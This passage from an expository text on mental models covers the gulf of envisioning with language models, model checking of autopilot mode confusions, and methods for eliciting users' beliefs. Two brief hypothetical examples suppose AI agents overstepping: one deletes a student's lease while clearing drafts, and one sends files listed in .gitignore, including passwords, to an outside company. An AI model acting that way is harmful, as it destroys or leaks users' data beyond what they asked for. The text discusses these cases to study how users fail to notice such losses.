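Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that language models call for a third gulf. In their view, a model narrows the gulf of execution because the user no longer has to turn an intention into commands, but it may widen the gulf of evaluation because its output varies and it does not show how it produced that output. The remaining difficulty comes earlier, in forming the intention, the second of Norman's stages. Designers of ordinary software could take the intention for granted because buttons and menus helped to shape it, but a user facing an empty text box has to form it without that help.

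The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do and leads it to a good result. For example, a man types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets something generic. A better prompt would say that Taylor is his best friend and is retiring, and ask for a toast of about five minutes that includes a joke and wishes him well on the golf course. Three gaps separate the two prompts.

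The capability gap is the difficulty of framing the task so that the model can do it. Subramonyam and colleagues write mostly about the difficulty of saying how to do the task, although the name suggests ignorance of the model's abilities. A person who cuts two pages to one makes many choices about what to keep, and may never have put them into words. Even a familiar routine, such as making a sandwich, is hard to explain without doing it.

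The instruction gap is the difficulty of finding words that will have the intended effect. The man might tell the model to act as an event host or to make the toast heartfelt, but he cannot know in advance how much each phrase will change the result. Slightly different wordings that a human listener would treat as equivalent can produce very different toasts.

The intentionality gap appears when he reads the result. Because he never planned a toast, he has nothing to compare it with. He can judge whether the toast reads well, but not whether the model could do better, or how. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this gap from the gulf of evaluation, which comes from unclear feedback. A designer can narrow that gulf with a better display, but this would not help someone who has not worked out what he wants.

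They describe three ways of working. The man can state the goal, which takes little effort and may be good enough. He can plan the toast first and put the plan into the prompt. Or he can use a specialised tool that asks for missing details, such as who the audience is. They warn that people who state the goal and then correct the output become fixated on the first version they see, so the man may go on polishing a mediocre toast when he would do better to start again.

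They based this on existing psychology and an examination of three products, and did not test it on users. Some of the psychology also supports it less strongly than it seems to. For example, they cite a study in which artists who spent more time rearranging objects before drawing a still life produced work that experts judged to be better, but this may be because better artists explore more.

The new gulf also overlaps with the old ones. The instruction gap looks like semantic distance in the gulf of execution, because the man is searching for an expression that the system will interpret as he intends. The case for novelty is strongest for the intentionality gap, since Norman assumes in his last stage that the person has a goal clear enough to judge the result by.

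Researchers still regard the problem as open. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the gulf of envisioning a core challenge and recommends both interfaces that make prompts easier to build and models that understand their users better. Adding controls can bring back the older difficulties. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) found that artists and hobbyists wanted an explanation of an image generator's "creativity strength" setting, whose name gave them little idea of what it did.

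### Programs that take many steps

An agent is a program, often built on a language model, that carries out a series of actions in response to one request. The student's assistant is a simple agent that has to search the folder, decide which files count as old drafts and delete them. Norman's letter-writer formed four intentions and could check the outcome of each. If he asked an agent to improve the letter, he would supply only the first intention and might see only the final printout.

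He would then be the bystander Norman had warned about in describing "overautomation". Norman saw the opposite danger in weak tools, which leave the user too much work. The form of the interface may also affect which role people expect to play. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early office computer, Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or co-worker.

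The last of the seven stages, comparing the outcome with the goal, has a weakness when applied to agents. The student wanted free space, and after the agent has finished she has it. Her goal didn't mention the lease, so the outcome meets it even if the lease is gone. To notice the loss, she would have to check the outcome against everything she would mind losing, and she probably never listed those things. A log of the agent's actions would contain the answer, but possibly as hundreds of file operations, which leaves a long semantic distance between the log and her question. English steps like those in the spreadsheet study might shorten it. These are deductions from the framework, and experiments would be needed to show how often people miss such losses.

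### How much the framework explains

Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who coined the term "direct manipulation", defined it by properties such as visible objects and quick, reversible actions. Hutchins and colleagues doubted that a list of surface features could explain why such systems work. Their account predicts that a program with these features can still be tiring if it makes people act at too low a level for their task. They reported that some new systems of the time were engaging at first but became clumsy as users gained experience.

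The stages also predict trade-offs that would look like unrelated complaints in a list of usability problems. For example, a menu helps people form an intention and specify an action, but it often slows execution. We would therefore expect beginners to like the menu and experts to resent it, and improving it for either group may make it worse for the other.

These predictions are only rough, because there is no unit for the width of a gulf. Hutchins and colleagues admitted that they knew no way to measure the trade-offs. *Towards demystification of direct manipulation* (Kieras, Meyer and Ballas, 2001) later applied cognitive modelling, which simulates a user's mental steps, to the gulf of execution. Some basic terms have also stayed vague. *Instrumental Interaction* (2024) points out that neither Shneiderman nor Hutchins and colleagues defined the "object of interest" that users are supposed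 to manipulate.

Researchers can also place the same difficulty in different gulfs. Liu and colleagues treat many problems with natural-language interfaces as forms or consequences of the gulf of execution, while Subramonyam and colleagues think language models have narrowed that gulf and shifted the difficulty elsewhere. Both accounts could explain why a user cannot find the right words. The framework is therefore more useful for working out where to look for false beliefs than for choosing between explanations of a particular failure.

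The framework also works best for people who know what they want. Norman allowed for exceptions, such as a plant operator who may have no particular goal until an alarm sounds, and who afterwards has to judge both his action and the diagnosis behind it. Hutchins and colleagues considered people who know too little about a subject to form an intention, and concluded that the difficulty lies in the task, not the interface. That conclusion was reasonable for a drawing program, which is not meant to teach drawing, but it is less convincing for a chat assistant, which many people use because they know little about the subject.

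The gulf of envisioning allows for vague intentions but still assumes that the user starts with a goal. Some people type a loose request and discover what they want by reading the response. They evaluate the output before they form an intention, so a researcher who scored their first prompt as a failure would be counting exploration as error.

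## Formal analysis: computing where a user's model and the machine diverge

An analyst can describe a machine with fixed rules as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and the rules for moving between them. A thermostat in heating mode has two states, furnace on and furnace off, and the room's temperature moves it between them. A person's beliefs about a machine can take the same form, usually with fewer states or simpler rules. A computer can then feed the same events to both descriptions and search for a point where they disagree. This search tests whether the simplified model keeps matching the machine whatever happens next, the condition that failed for Moray's two pumps.

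### A climb on the Boeing 737

On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot can tell the autopilot to climb at a chosen rate by selecting vertical-speed mode (V/S). The autopilot sets the nose angle to hold that rate, while the engines hold the selected airspeed if they can. If the pilot asks for a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the aircraft slows down. Level change mode (LVL CHG) gives priority to airspeed and accepts whatever rate of climb results.

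The work psychologist Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results*, wrote out the rule by which the autopilot abandons the first mode for the second. Pilots call this change a reversion. Leaving aside conditions that don't matter here, the machine has three rules:

1. If the pilot presses V/S, the mode becomes V/S.
2. If the pilot presses LVL CHG, the mode becomes LVL CHG.
3. If the mode is V/S, the airspeed is more than 5 knots below the selected speed, and the airspeed is not increasing, the mode becomes LVL CHG.

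Some pilots do not know the third rule. Suppose one knows only rules 1 and 2, so in his model the mode changes only when he presses a button. He selects 250 knots and 2,500 feet a minute in an aircraft that can sustain only 1,800 at that speed (the figures are invented).

| Event | Airspeed (knots) | Autopilot's mode | Mode in the pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses V/S | 250 | V/S | V/S |
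| Engines reach their limit and the aircraft slows | 246, falling | V/S | V/S |
| Aircraft slows further | 244, falling | LVL CHG | V/S |
| Autopilot lowers the nose and the aircraft regains speed | 250, steady | LVL CHG | V/S |

The two descriptions diverge when the airspeed drops below 245 knots. By the last line the airspeed is back to normal, but the aircraft is climbing at 1,800 feet a minute. At that rate, a pilot who has told a controller he will climb 10,000 feet in four minutes will need about five and a half.

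A computer can find this divergence using only two values for the airspeed, "adequate" and "too low and not rising", instead of exact speeds. Combined with the autopilot's two possible modes and the two in the pilot's model, these give eight combinations. The program starts with V/S in both and adequate speed, then tries every event in every order. When the airspeed falls and rule 3 then applies, the program reaches a combination in which the autopilot's mode differs from the one in the pilot's model.

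A pilot who remembers only part of the rule makes the opposite mistake. Suppose he forgets that the autopilot reverts only if the airspeed is not increasing. When he raises the selected speed from 250 to 280 knots during a climb, he will expect a reversion because the aircraft is now 30 knots too slow. But the autopilot stays in V/S while the aircraft accelerates towards 280, so he needs the full rule to predict the mode correctly.

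### Searching every sequence of events

Real autopilots have too many combinations to work through by hand. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied model checking, a method that computer scientists use to find errors in hardware designs. A program explores every state that a described system can reach and tests whether a stated condition, called an invariant, holds in all of them. If the invariant fails, the program prints the events that led to the failure. Rushby's invariant was that the machine and the user's model agree.

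Rushby tried this on an incident from a NASA study of 22 airline crews in simulators. An MD-88 crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the selected height. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot entered a mode that levels the aircraft off, and disarmed the capture because that mode had taken over the job. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical-speed mode with no limit on the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The capture had armed, but his adjustment had cancelled it.

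In Rushby's model of the pilot's understanding, an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. Three events are enough to make this model diverge from the machine: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects another way of climbing. Rushby did not know how closely his rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and he offered the exercise only as a demonstration.

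He saw the search as an addition to simulator trials. A test pilot represents a line pilot far better than a few rules do, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. A model checker covers all of them, but with a crude model of the pilot and a simplified model of the aircraft.

Disagreement about the current mode is not the only fault worth searching for. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), set conditions for an interface and a user's model to be adequate together. They begin with the task, which determines which of the machine's states the user has to tell apart. They then run the machine and the user's model in step and look for three kinds of combined state:

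- In an error state, the machine is in one mode and the user's model is in another, as on the 737 after the reversion.
- In a restricting state, the user can set off a mode change that his model does not contain. The MD-88 captain seems to have thought that the wheel changed only the rate of climb.
- In an augmenting state, the user's model contains a mode change that the machine will not make. On the 737, pressing the altitude-hold switch normally makes the aircraft hold its height, but it has no effect once the autopilot is following the radio beam down to the runway.

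The interface and the model are adequate for the task if no sequence of events leads to any of these. The user need not know everything about the machine, so a short manual may be adequate even when a longer one is not.

### When no model can be right

Learning one more rule would have spared the pilot the surprise of the reversion. Rushby's *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001) examines how the 737's autopilot captures an altitude, using descriptions published by Degani and colleagues, and finds a case that no rule would fix. An aircraft is climbing in vertical-speed mode towards 27,000 feet. At 25,000 feet the autopilot enters capture mode, ready to level off. As the aircraft passes 26,000 feet, the pilot dials in a new altitude.

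| New altitude (feet) | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 | Climbs and levels off there |
| 26,500 | Climbs and levels off there |
| 25,500 | Turns back, descends and levels off there |
| 24,500 | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot stores the altitude at which it entered capture mode, here 25,000 feet. If the new altitude lies beyond that point, the aircraft goes to it. Otherwise the autopilot returns to vertical-speed mode and keeps climbing.

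A pilot who has seen only the usual cases will probably conclude that capture mode always goes to the altitude in the window, which is wrong at 24,500 feet. The training manual implied a different model, in which turning the dial returns the autopilot to vertical-speed mode and the aircraft levels off only if the new altitude is ahead of it. A pilot who believes this will expect an endless climb at 25,500 feet and get a descent. Rushby concluded that no compromise between the two models could avoid both errors, because the display never shows the stored altitude. A crew met the problem in 1989 while climbing through 26,500 feet towards 27,000, when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. They dialled in the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing slowly until the controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet.

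Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, went further and claimed that most automation surprises in the literature come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately. If so, an analyst can expose the flaw with a generic model built from the displays and the manual, without finding out what any particular pilot believes. The altitude capture example supports this claim, but the reversion from vertical-speed mode does not. In the reversion, the pilot can see the mode, the airspeed and the selected speed, and a mental model that includes the full rule matches the autopilot exactly, so the surprise depends on what the pilot has learned and remembered.

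### What makes fixed rules opaque

A machine can be opaque even though engineers wrote down its every rule, partly because there are so many rules. Javaux counted 44 for entering and leaving four of the 737's modes, and estimated that a pilot would have to remember more than 100 or even 200 for the whole autopilot. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, traced autopilots from the Boeing 727 of 1964 to the 777 of 1995. They concluded that manufacturers had added functions piece by piece, apparently without a consistent scheme, so a pilot cannot work out an unfamiliar mode from general principles.

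Each rule may also have several conditions, so the same action works in one situation and fails in another. When a 737 crew abandons a take-off at high speed, the pilot pulls the thrust levers back to idle and the automatic throttle stops controlling them. Below 64 knots it keeps controlling them, so the levers move forward again if the pilot releases them without first switching the system off.

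Changes that nobody commanded are harder still to anticipate, because the event that causes them may seem to have nothing to do with the autopilot. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) describes a surprise that happened several times on the Airbus A320. A crew on approach was descending steeply in vertical-speed mode. As Airbus recommended, they had set the selected altitude to the height they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing. They then extended the flaps too early, which lowered the maximum permitted speed below their actual speed. To protect the aircraft, the autopilot switched to a mode that controls airspeed and heads for the selected altitude. Because that altitude was above them, the aircraft began to climb.

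The display often gives pilots little help in working out why a mode changed. On the 737, the label LVL CHG never appears on the pilots' mode display. After a reversion in a climb, V/S is replaced by "N1" for the engines and "MCP SPD" for the nose angle, and the pilot has to know that this pair means level change. In one case, the display shows ALT HOLD while vertical navigation is still in control. None of these labels gives the reason for a change.

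Javaux could not find all the rules in the pilots' manual. It described the conditions for the reversion in the sections on speed protection, away from those on vertical-speed mode, and it left out some behaviour that instructors knew about. He also had to use the maintenance manual, interviews and simulator sessions, and few pilots could do the same.

### How correct knowledge erodes

Javaux first looked for an explanation in the complexity of the rules. To decide whether a rule with three conditions applies, a person checks them one at a time and can stop at the first false one. If each is as likely to be true as false, the average number of checks is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4, or 1.75. His measure identified three rules that pilots were known to struggle with, but it could not predict which parts of a rule they would forget. Vakil and Hansman had some success with a measure that counts the independent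 paths through a diagram of a mode change. Changes that pilots called complex in a survey scored high on it, but finding a change complex is different from having a wrong belief about it.

Javaux then proposed that pilots start with fairly accurate knowledge and that experience simplifies it in two ways. In frequential simplification, pilots forget a condition that is almost always true. For example, they press the 737's altitude-hold switch several times on a normal flight. It works unless the autopilot is following the beam to the runway, when pilots rarely want it. They forget this exception and remember only the rule "press the switch and the aircraft holds its altitude". Observers see pilots on approach press the switch repeatedly to no effect. If a rule hardly ever operates, as with the reversion from vertical-speed mode, pilots may forget the whole rule.

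In inferential simplification, pilots merge similar rules and apply the result where it does not hold. During an ordinary climb in level change or vertical-speed mode, the autopilot levels off as the aircraft nears the selected altitude. After an abandoned landing, it does so only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began and the tail stabiliser's setting suits a single autopilot. Both conditions are nearly always met, so pilots can easily forget them and apply the rule from ordinary climbs. If the selected altitude was only 800 feet above, the aircraft will climb through it while the pilot waits for the autopilot to level off.

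Javaux compared his account with the gaps that Nadine Sarter and David Woods had found among 737 pilots, and with what instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena told him. He reported that it explained "most if not all" of the known difficulties, and that instructors confirmed several gaps he had predicted before anyone mentioned them. Those predictions are better evidence than the explanations of known difficulties, but he gave no count of successes and failures and called the results preliminary. Instructors, some of whom rarely flew passengers, also supplied the theory's estimates of how often each condition held, so the same group contributed to the theory and judged its predictions.

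Even so, an analyst can use the account to choose which model to try. Crow and colleagues gave their simulated A320 pilot a model without the rare change to a climb, and the search found the incident. When they changed the autopilot to stay in vertical-speed mode and reduce the rate of descent, as Airbus had already done, a search of the autopilot alone found no problem. They acknowledged that they knew the answer in advance, so this shows only that the method can recover a known fault.

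Another approach is to ask experts. In a study Javaux was carrying out for Airbus, seven instructors and test pilots rated, from 1 to 4, how important each condition was to safety in 268 mode-change scenarios on the A340. Conditions rated below 2.5 could be left out of what pilots must know. The experts agreed on some mode changes and differed widely on others. They based their ratings on incidents they recalled, and Crow and colleagues thought such a method would probably miss cases like the A320's climb.

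### Trying the predictions on ten pilots

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) objected to guessing what pilots wrongly believe, so in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* they assumed that the pilot knows the rules but may miss a change. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places, and a move can happen only when every place that feeds it holds a token. One token marked the autopilot's state and another marked the state the pilot was aware of. If the pilot misses a change, only the autopilot's token moves, and later moves that need both tokens together are blocked. The analyst can therefore look for blocked moves instead of listing every possible false belief.

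They designed an autopilot, found three such conflicts in it, and built them into one simulator flight. The ten volunteers were general aviation (light aircraft) pilots with 55 to 12,000 hours of experience. They had a 20-minute tutorial on the autopilot, had to recall its logic correctly at least twice, and trained in the simulator for an hour, including practice in recovering from the critical situations. The pilots also knew that something abnormal would happen.

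| Conflict | Pilots who met it | Noticed | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to level off, close to maximum speed: the autopilot climbs | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Brief overspeed near the target altitude: the autopilot disconnects | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Told to accelerate during a descent: the autopilot levels off | 9 | 8 | 1 |

In the first conflict, eight pilots climbed towards another aircraft. They had been busy entering instructions, and all eight said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the climb. In the second, they were already watching the altimeter because the target was close. Only one pilot understood the third conflict. The others thought the autopilot had failed, although they had learned the rules that produced the conflict shortly before.

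The results suggest that correct knowledge does not protect a pilot who misses a change or has to combine two rules under pressure. They are weaker evidence for the method, because the scenario contained no mode changes that the analysis had classed as harmless, so the experiment could not show whether the method separates dangerous changes from safe ones. The conflicts also came in a fixed order and at different levels of workload, and nothing in the analysis indicated that pilots would handle the second much better than the other two.

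### What the analyst has to supply

Rushby accepted that an analyst has no direct access to an operator's mental model. This hardly matters when the design hides something essential, such as the stored capture altitude, because every model built from the display fails. In other cases, the result depends on which model the analyst assumes. For example, a search finds no fault if the pilot's model includes the machine's full reversion rule, but finds one immediately if rule 3 is missing from the pilot's model. Pizziol and colleagues don't have to choose a false belief for the pilot, but they do have to assume which changes the pilot will miss, and they could not guarantee that their method finds every conflict. None of these searches shows how often a divergence will occur or whether the pilot will notice it in time.

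The method also needs a written, simplified version of the machine's rules, since exact speeds and heights can produce more states than a program can explore. Analysts can justify most simplifications by allowing the model more behaviors than the real aircraft has. If the model then has no fault of the kind they are looking for, neither does the real aircraft, provided that the rules are right. However, the analysis will occasionally flag a sequence that could never happen on the real aircraft.

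A system that has learned its behaviour from examples has no such list of rules. An analyst could still examine the fixed logic around it, for instance by treating "the camera loses the lane marking" as an event that may happen at any moment. The search would then show whether a driver could think the car was still steering after it had stopped doing so, but it could not show on which roads the camera was likely to fail.

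## Methods for finding out and scoring what people believe

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person's mental model into a form that others can examine. A program can compare an operator's model with the machine only after someone has written the model down. Participants produce something, such as a sentence, a drawing or a guess, and an analyst infers their beliefs from it. The procedures are based on different assumptions about what form a belief takes, so they can give different results for the same person.

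Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a householder holds the valve theory of the thermostat.

| Method | What the householder does | What the analyst gets | What kind of model it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Answers questions about the heating | A transcript | Beliefs he can put into words |
| Thinking aloud | Says what comes to mind while using the dial | A running commentary | Beliefs he is using at that moment |
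| Teaching back | Explains the heating to the researcher, as if to a newcomer | A connected explanation | A model complete enough to teach |
| Drawing | Sketches the system and labels it | A diagram of parts and links | A structural model |
| Card sorting or similarity ratings | Puts cards such as "dial" and "furnace" into piles, or rates how closely each pair is related | Groups or a network of concepts | A web of associations |
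| Comprehension questionnaire | Marks statements true or false | A score | Separate facts with right answers |
| Prediction test | Says what the heating will do in given cases | Right and wrong predictions | A functional model |
| Probes in a realistic task | Heats a cold house while the researcher asks questions or stages events | Answers and actions at chosen moments | A model in use, with a picture of the current state |

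Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) warn in their proposal for a workshop on *Methods and Challenges in the Generative and Agentic AI Era* that these different assumptions make results hard to compare across studies.

### Letting people talk

An interviewer can follow up an unexpected answer, so interviews are good for discovering beliefs. Kempton could not have written a questionnaire about the valve theory before hearing people describe it. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a guide to testing whether people understand AI systems, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) warn that interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. A question can also create the belief it asks about, as when Bill made up the feedback theory while answering Kempton. Asking Bill what he did with the dial last night would be safer than asking him how thermostats work, since he can answer the first question from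 memory.

Interviews can also cover too little. A field study of eight panel operators, who run petrochemical plants from a control room, led the psychologist Gary Klein, Ron Besuijen of Nova Chemicals and a colleague to widen their definition of a mental model. ShadowBox Training, Klein's company, lists the parts of a mental model as how the system works, how it fails, workarounds and confusions. Failures matter a great deal in this job. *The Application of Cognitive Psychology to Decision Making during Critical Events* (Borders, Besuijen and Klein, 2022) describes operators' decisions as one of the layers of protection that stop a sequence of events from leading to a disaster.

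Kempton's Jonelle shows what the wider definition adds. Her explanation of why she had to turn the dial past 70 was probably wrong, but the workaround was sound, because the furnace did start. An interviewer who asked only how the heating worked would have recorded the explanation and missed the workaround. But under the wider definition, nearly everything an operator knows counts as part of the mental model, which is what Rouse and Morris feared would happen to the term. Eight operators are also too few to show that the four parts suit other jobs. Still, interviewers can easily ask when a system goes wrong and what people do about it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest a similar question for AI, asking users to imagine when the system might give wrong answers.

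Thinking aloud keeps the person closer to the task. A householder coming in from the cold might say, "It's freezing, I'll put it up to 75." He might believe that the furnace will burn harder, or he might want warmer air until the furniture heats up. The commentary records what he noticed and did, but he has no reason to mention a belief he takes for granted. The researcher can ask him why, but the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who did much to establish the method, argued that asking for reasons makes people think differently, whereas voicing their current thoughts does not disturb them much.

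In teaching back, the householder explains the heating to the researcher, who plays a newcomer about to look after the house and can ask naive questions without hinting at an answer. A householder who believes the valve theory will probably tell the newcomer to turn the dial well up to warm the place quickly. But people simplify for beginners, so he may leave out things he knows. Hoffman and colleagues also cite many studies in which explaining something improved the explainer's own understanding, so the householder may finish the session with a better model than he had at the start.

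### Two threats to self-report

All three methods rely on what people say about themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their own behaviour, and instead explain it with a plausible theory of why someone would act that way.

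A householder who explains why he turned up the dial may be doing the same. But the experiment is weaker evidence against asking people how a machine works. No shopper could have detected the effect of position, because each made one choice and the effect appears only in the totals. The shoppers were also wrong about what caused an action, whereas a man who says that a thermostat works like a gas pedal is reporting what he thinks, which he is in a good position to know. He can't reliably say whether this belief, habit, or the cold made him turn up the dial.

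People's ratings of their own understanding can be too high, as Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) showed in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write out step by step how some of the devices worked and rate themselves again. The ratings fell, because many participants had discovered that they could not explain what they thought they understood. The ratings fell much less, or not at all, for capital cities, procedures such as baking cookies, and film plots. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that people mistake what they can work out with a device in front of them for what they already know.

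People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor measure of it, especially if they give them before trying to explain anything. Hoffman and colleagues recommend making people spell out their reasoning, which corrects their overconfidence. Like teaching back, this can also change what people believe, so a researcher who wants to know what they believed beforehand has to collect their predictions first.

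### Drawings and cards

Some people find it easier to draw a layout than to describe it. But people with valve and feedback theories of a thermostat might make the same drawing, with a dial on the wall, a wire and a furnace. They disagree about what the wire does, and the drawing will show this only if the researcher asks them to label it. Hoffman and colleagues mention a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who made more adequate diagrams did not do better on a prediction task.

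To score a drawing or an explanation, an analyst can break it into propositions and count how many also appear in an expert's account. Hoffman and colleagues break an explanation of cruise control into six propositions, including that a magnet sits on the drive shaft and that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A driver who knows only that the unit calculates the speed and adjusts the engine until someone switches it off would score two out of six, although that is most of what he needs for driving. A driver who knows five of the six but also believes that ordinary cruise control brakes for slower cars would score five, because the count has no penalty for false beliefs. The score measures how complete a model is, so the analyst has to list errors separately.

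Card sorting needs no drawing skill, and a computer can analyse the results. In a variant called Pathfinder, people rate how closely concepts are related, and a program turns the ratings into a network that keeps only the strongest links. Researchers can then compare the networks of novices and experts. UX Magazine describes a study of fighter pilots, led by Roger Schvaneveldt, in which the experts' models resembled one another more than the novices' did. York University quotes a 2001 study of teamwork by Smith-Jentsch and colleagues, in which trainees sorted cards more consistently after an hour of computer-based training.

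People can sort cards the same way and still be wrong about the machine. Someone who thinks a thermostat's dial controls how hot the furnace burns and someone who thinks it controls only when the furnace stops would probably both put "dial" in the same pile as "furnace". The pile shows that they see the two as related, but not how they think one affects the other. Hoffman and colleagues say the method's main weakness is that it may reveal little about events and processes. Card sorting is better for finding out which functions people confuse, for instance whether drivers group lane centring with a system that only warns them when they drift.

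### Questionnaires

A questionnaire can reach hundreds of people, and anyone can score it the same way. The researcher has to know the likely beliefs before writing the questions, so interviews usually come first. A statement such as "The furnace burns hotter when the dial is higher" can also produce misleading answers, because a householder who has never thought about it has to decide on the spot and may take the idea from the question. Guessing adds more error, since someone who knows nothing will get about half of the true-or-false items right.

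One alternative is to show people several explanations and ask which is closest to their own view. Another is to ask them to find the faults in an explanation that contains deliberate mistakes. This can reveal where someone's understanding is too simple, but people often protect simple ideas with what Hoffman and colleagues call knowledge shields, arguments that explain away a difficulty. Jonelle's "bigger push" for the furnace could be one, since it let her keep part of the valve theory when nothing happened at 70.

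Some questionnaires measure how well people feel they understand a system. Hoffman and colleagues designed a scale of this kind and tested it on eight volunteers, who rated good explanations of things such as cruise control and deliberately bad ones that included some incorrect statements. The good explanations scored about 43 points on average and the bad ones about 30, a difference that was only marginally significant with so few raters. The scale may be useful for judging whether an explanation satisfies people, but it cannot measure what they believe afterward, and a clear but false explanation might score well.

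### Predictions and how to score them

A prediction test directly measures how well someone can foresee what a system will do. For the thermostat, the researcher might ask whether a cold house will warm up faster with the dial at 85 than at 68. People can reach the right answer for a bad reason, so Hoffman and colleagues advise collecting a confidence rating and a written justification with each prediction. They also want researchers to justify their choice of cases, since a test of only easy cases would make everyone look well informed.

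Scoring is harder when the machine is sometimes wrong, as in the large prediction studies of AI. Suppose a program reads 14 out of 20 handwritten forms correctly. Three users, who know the program but have not seen these results, predict whether it will read each form correctly. Ann predicts success every time. Ben foresees four of the six failures and 12 of the 14 successes. Carol expects errors on untidy handwriting and foresees all six failures, but only eight successes.

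| | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures foreseen, out of 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Successes foreseen, out of 14 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Overall agreement | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Average of the two rates | 50% | 76% | 79% |

Ann scores only ten points below Ben on overall agreement, although she foresaw none of the failures and he foresaw two-thirds of them. Her 70% is the program's success rate, which she would have scored without looking at the forms. She also ties with Carol, who makes the opposite mistake. Overall agreement becomes less useful as the program becomes more accurate. If the program had read 19 of the 20 forms correctly, Ann would score 95%, while a user who foresaw the one failure but wrongly doubted two successes would score 90%.

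The last row averages the shares of failures and successes foreseen. Anyone who always gives the same answer gets 50%, whatever the machine's success rate. But the average gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake, which may not matter equally to users. Suppose users type in any form they expect the program to misread, which takes one minute per form, and each failure they don't expect takes x minutes to fix. Ann loses 6x minutes, Ben loses 6 + 2x and Carol loses 12. Ann loses the least time if x is below 1.5, Ben if it is between 1.5 and 3, and Carol if it is higher. A study should therefore report both rates so that readers can weigh the two kinds of mistake for themselves.

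Twenty cases with six failures is also a small sample. Ben doubted six forms, and someone who picked six at random would catch at least four of the failures about one time in 27. That is reasonable evidence that Ben knows something, but only a rough measure of how much. *Navigating AI Errors*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that how well a person and an AI work together depends on the person's ability to detect errors as well as on the AI's accuracy. Overall agreement combines the two.

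### Probes in the middle of a task

People who answer questions well at a desk may not use what they know when they are busy. Researchers can therefore question people while they work, as Nadine Sarter and David Woods did with airline pilots in a simulator, or stage an event that someone with a false belief will handle badly. They can also wait until the task is over, replay a recording and ask what the person was thinking at each point. This avoids interrupting the work but gives the person time to construct an explanation.

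Asking operators questions during a task can change what they notice. A pilot asked which mode the autopilot is in may look at a label he might otherwise have ignored, so his answer may overstate what he knew before the question. Staged events avoid this hint, but each takes time, so one session can include only a few. A mistake may also have causes other than a wrong belief, such as a missed signal.

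Records of ordinary use can supplement staged events. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that what people do while playing a game with an AI offers evidence of their mental models beyond what they consciously report. It cites a study of a word-guessing game in which players tended to revise their models when something unexpected happened. A single probe or one final interview would miss such changes.

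Every method has blind spots, so Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one. To save effort, they suggest eliciting mental models from a representative 10 to 12 participants and checking whether those with better models perform better. If so, later studies might measure performance alone. This shortcut is risky because, with 12 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the check could easily pass or fail by chance.

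### How researchers choose a method

In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's models of AI systems. Some studies evaluated what people understood about one particular system, while others used a whole class of systems to elicit lay theories. Some methods assumed that people have functional or structural models of an AI, and some assumed that people understand it through an analogy or as if it were a person.

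The reviewers found that the type of system and the customs of each research community shaped the choice of method more than any theory of mental models did, especially in research on predictive and explainable AI and on autonomous and driver-assistance vehicles. So when two groups of researchers report that users have different mental models of similar systems, the users may differ, or the researchers may only have used different methods. The review ends with nine practical guidelines intended to make the choice of method more deliberate and the results easier to compare.

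The choice of method can decide whether a study finds a dangerous belief. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give the example of a programmer who thinks that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should leave out of the shared record. Such files often hold passwords, and if he is wrong, the agent may send them to an outside company. He could hold this belief and still draw the agent's parts correctly, sort cards as an expert would and rate his understanding highly. Asking him to predict whether the agent can open a particular file would expose the belief. But a researcher would have to suspect the belief before writing that question, and would most likely learn of it by listening to programmers talk about their work.

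## Teaching experiments: how a device works or how to operate it

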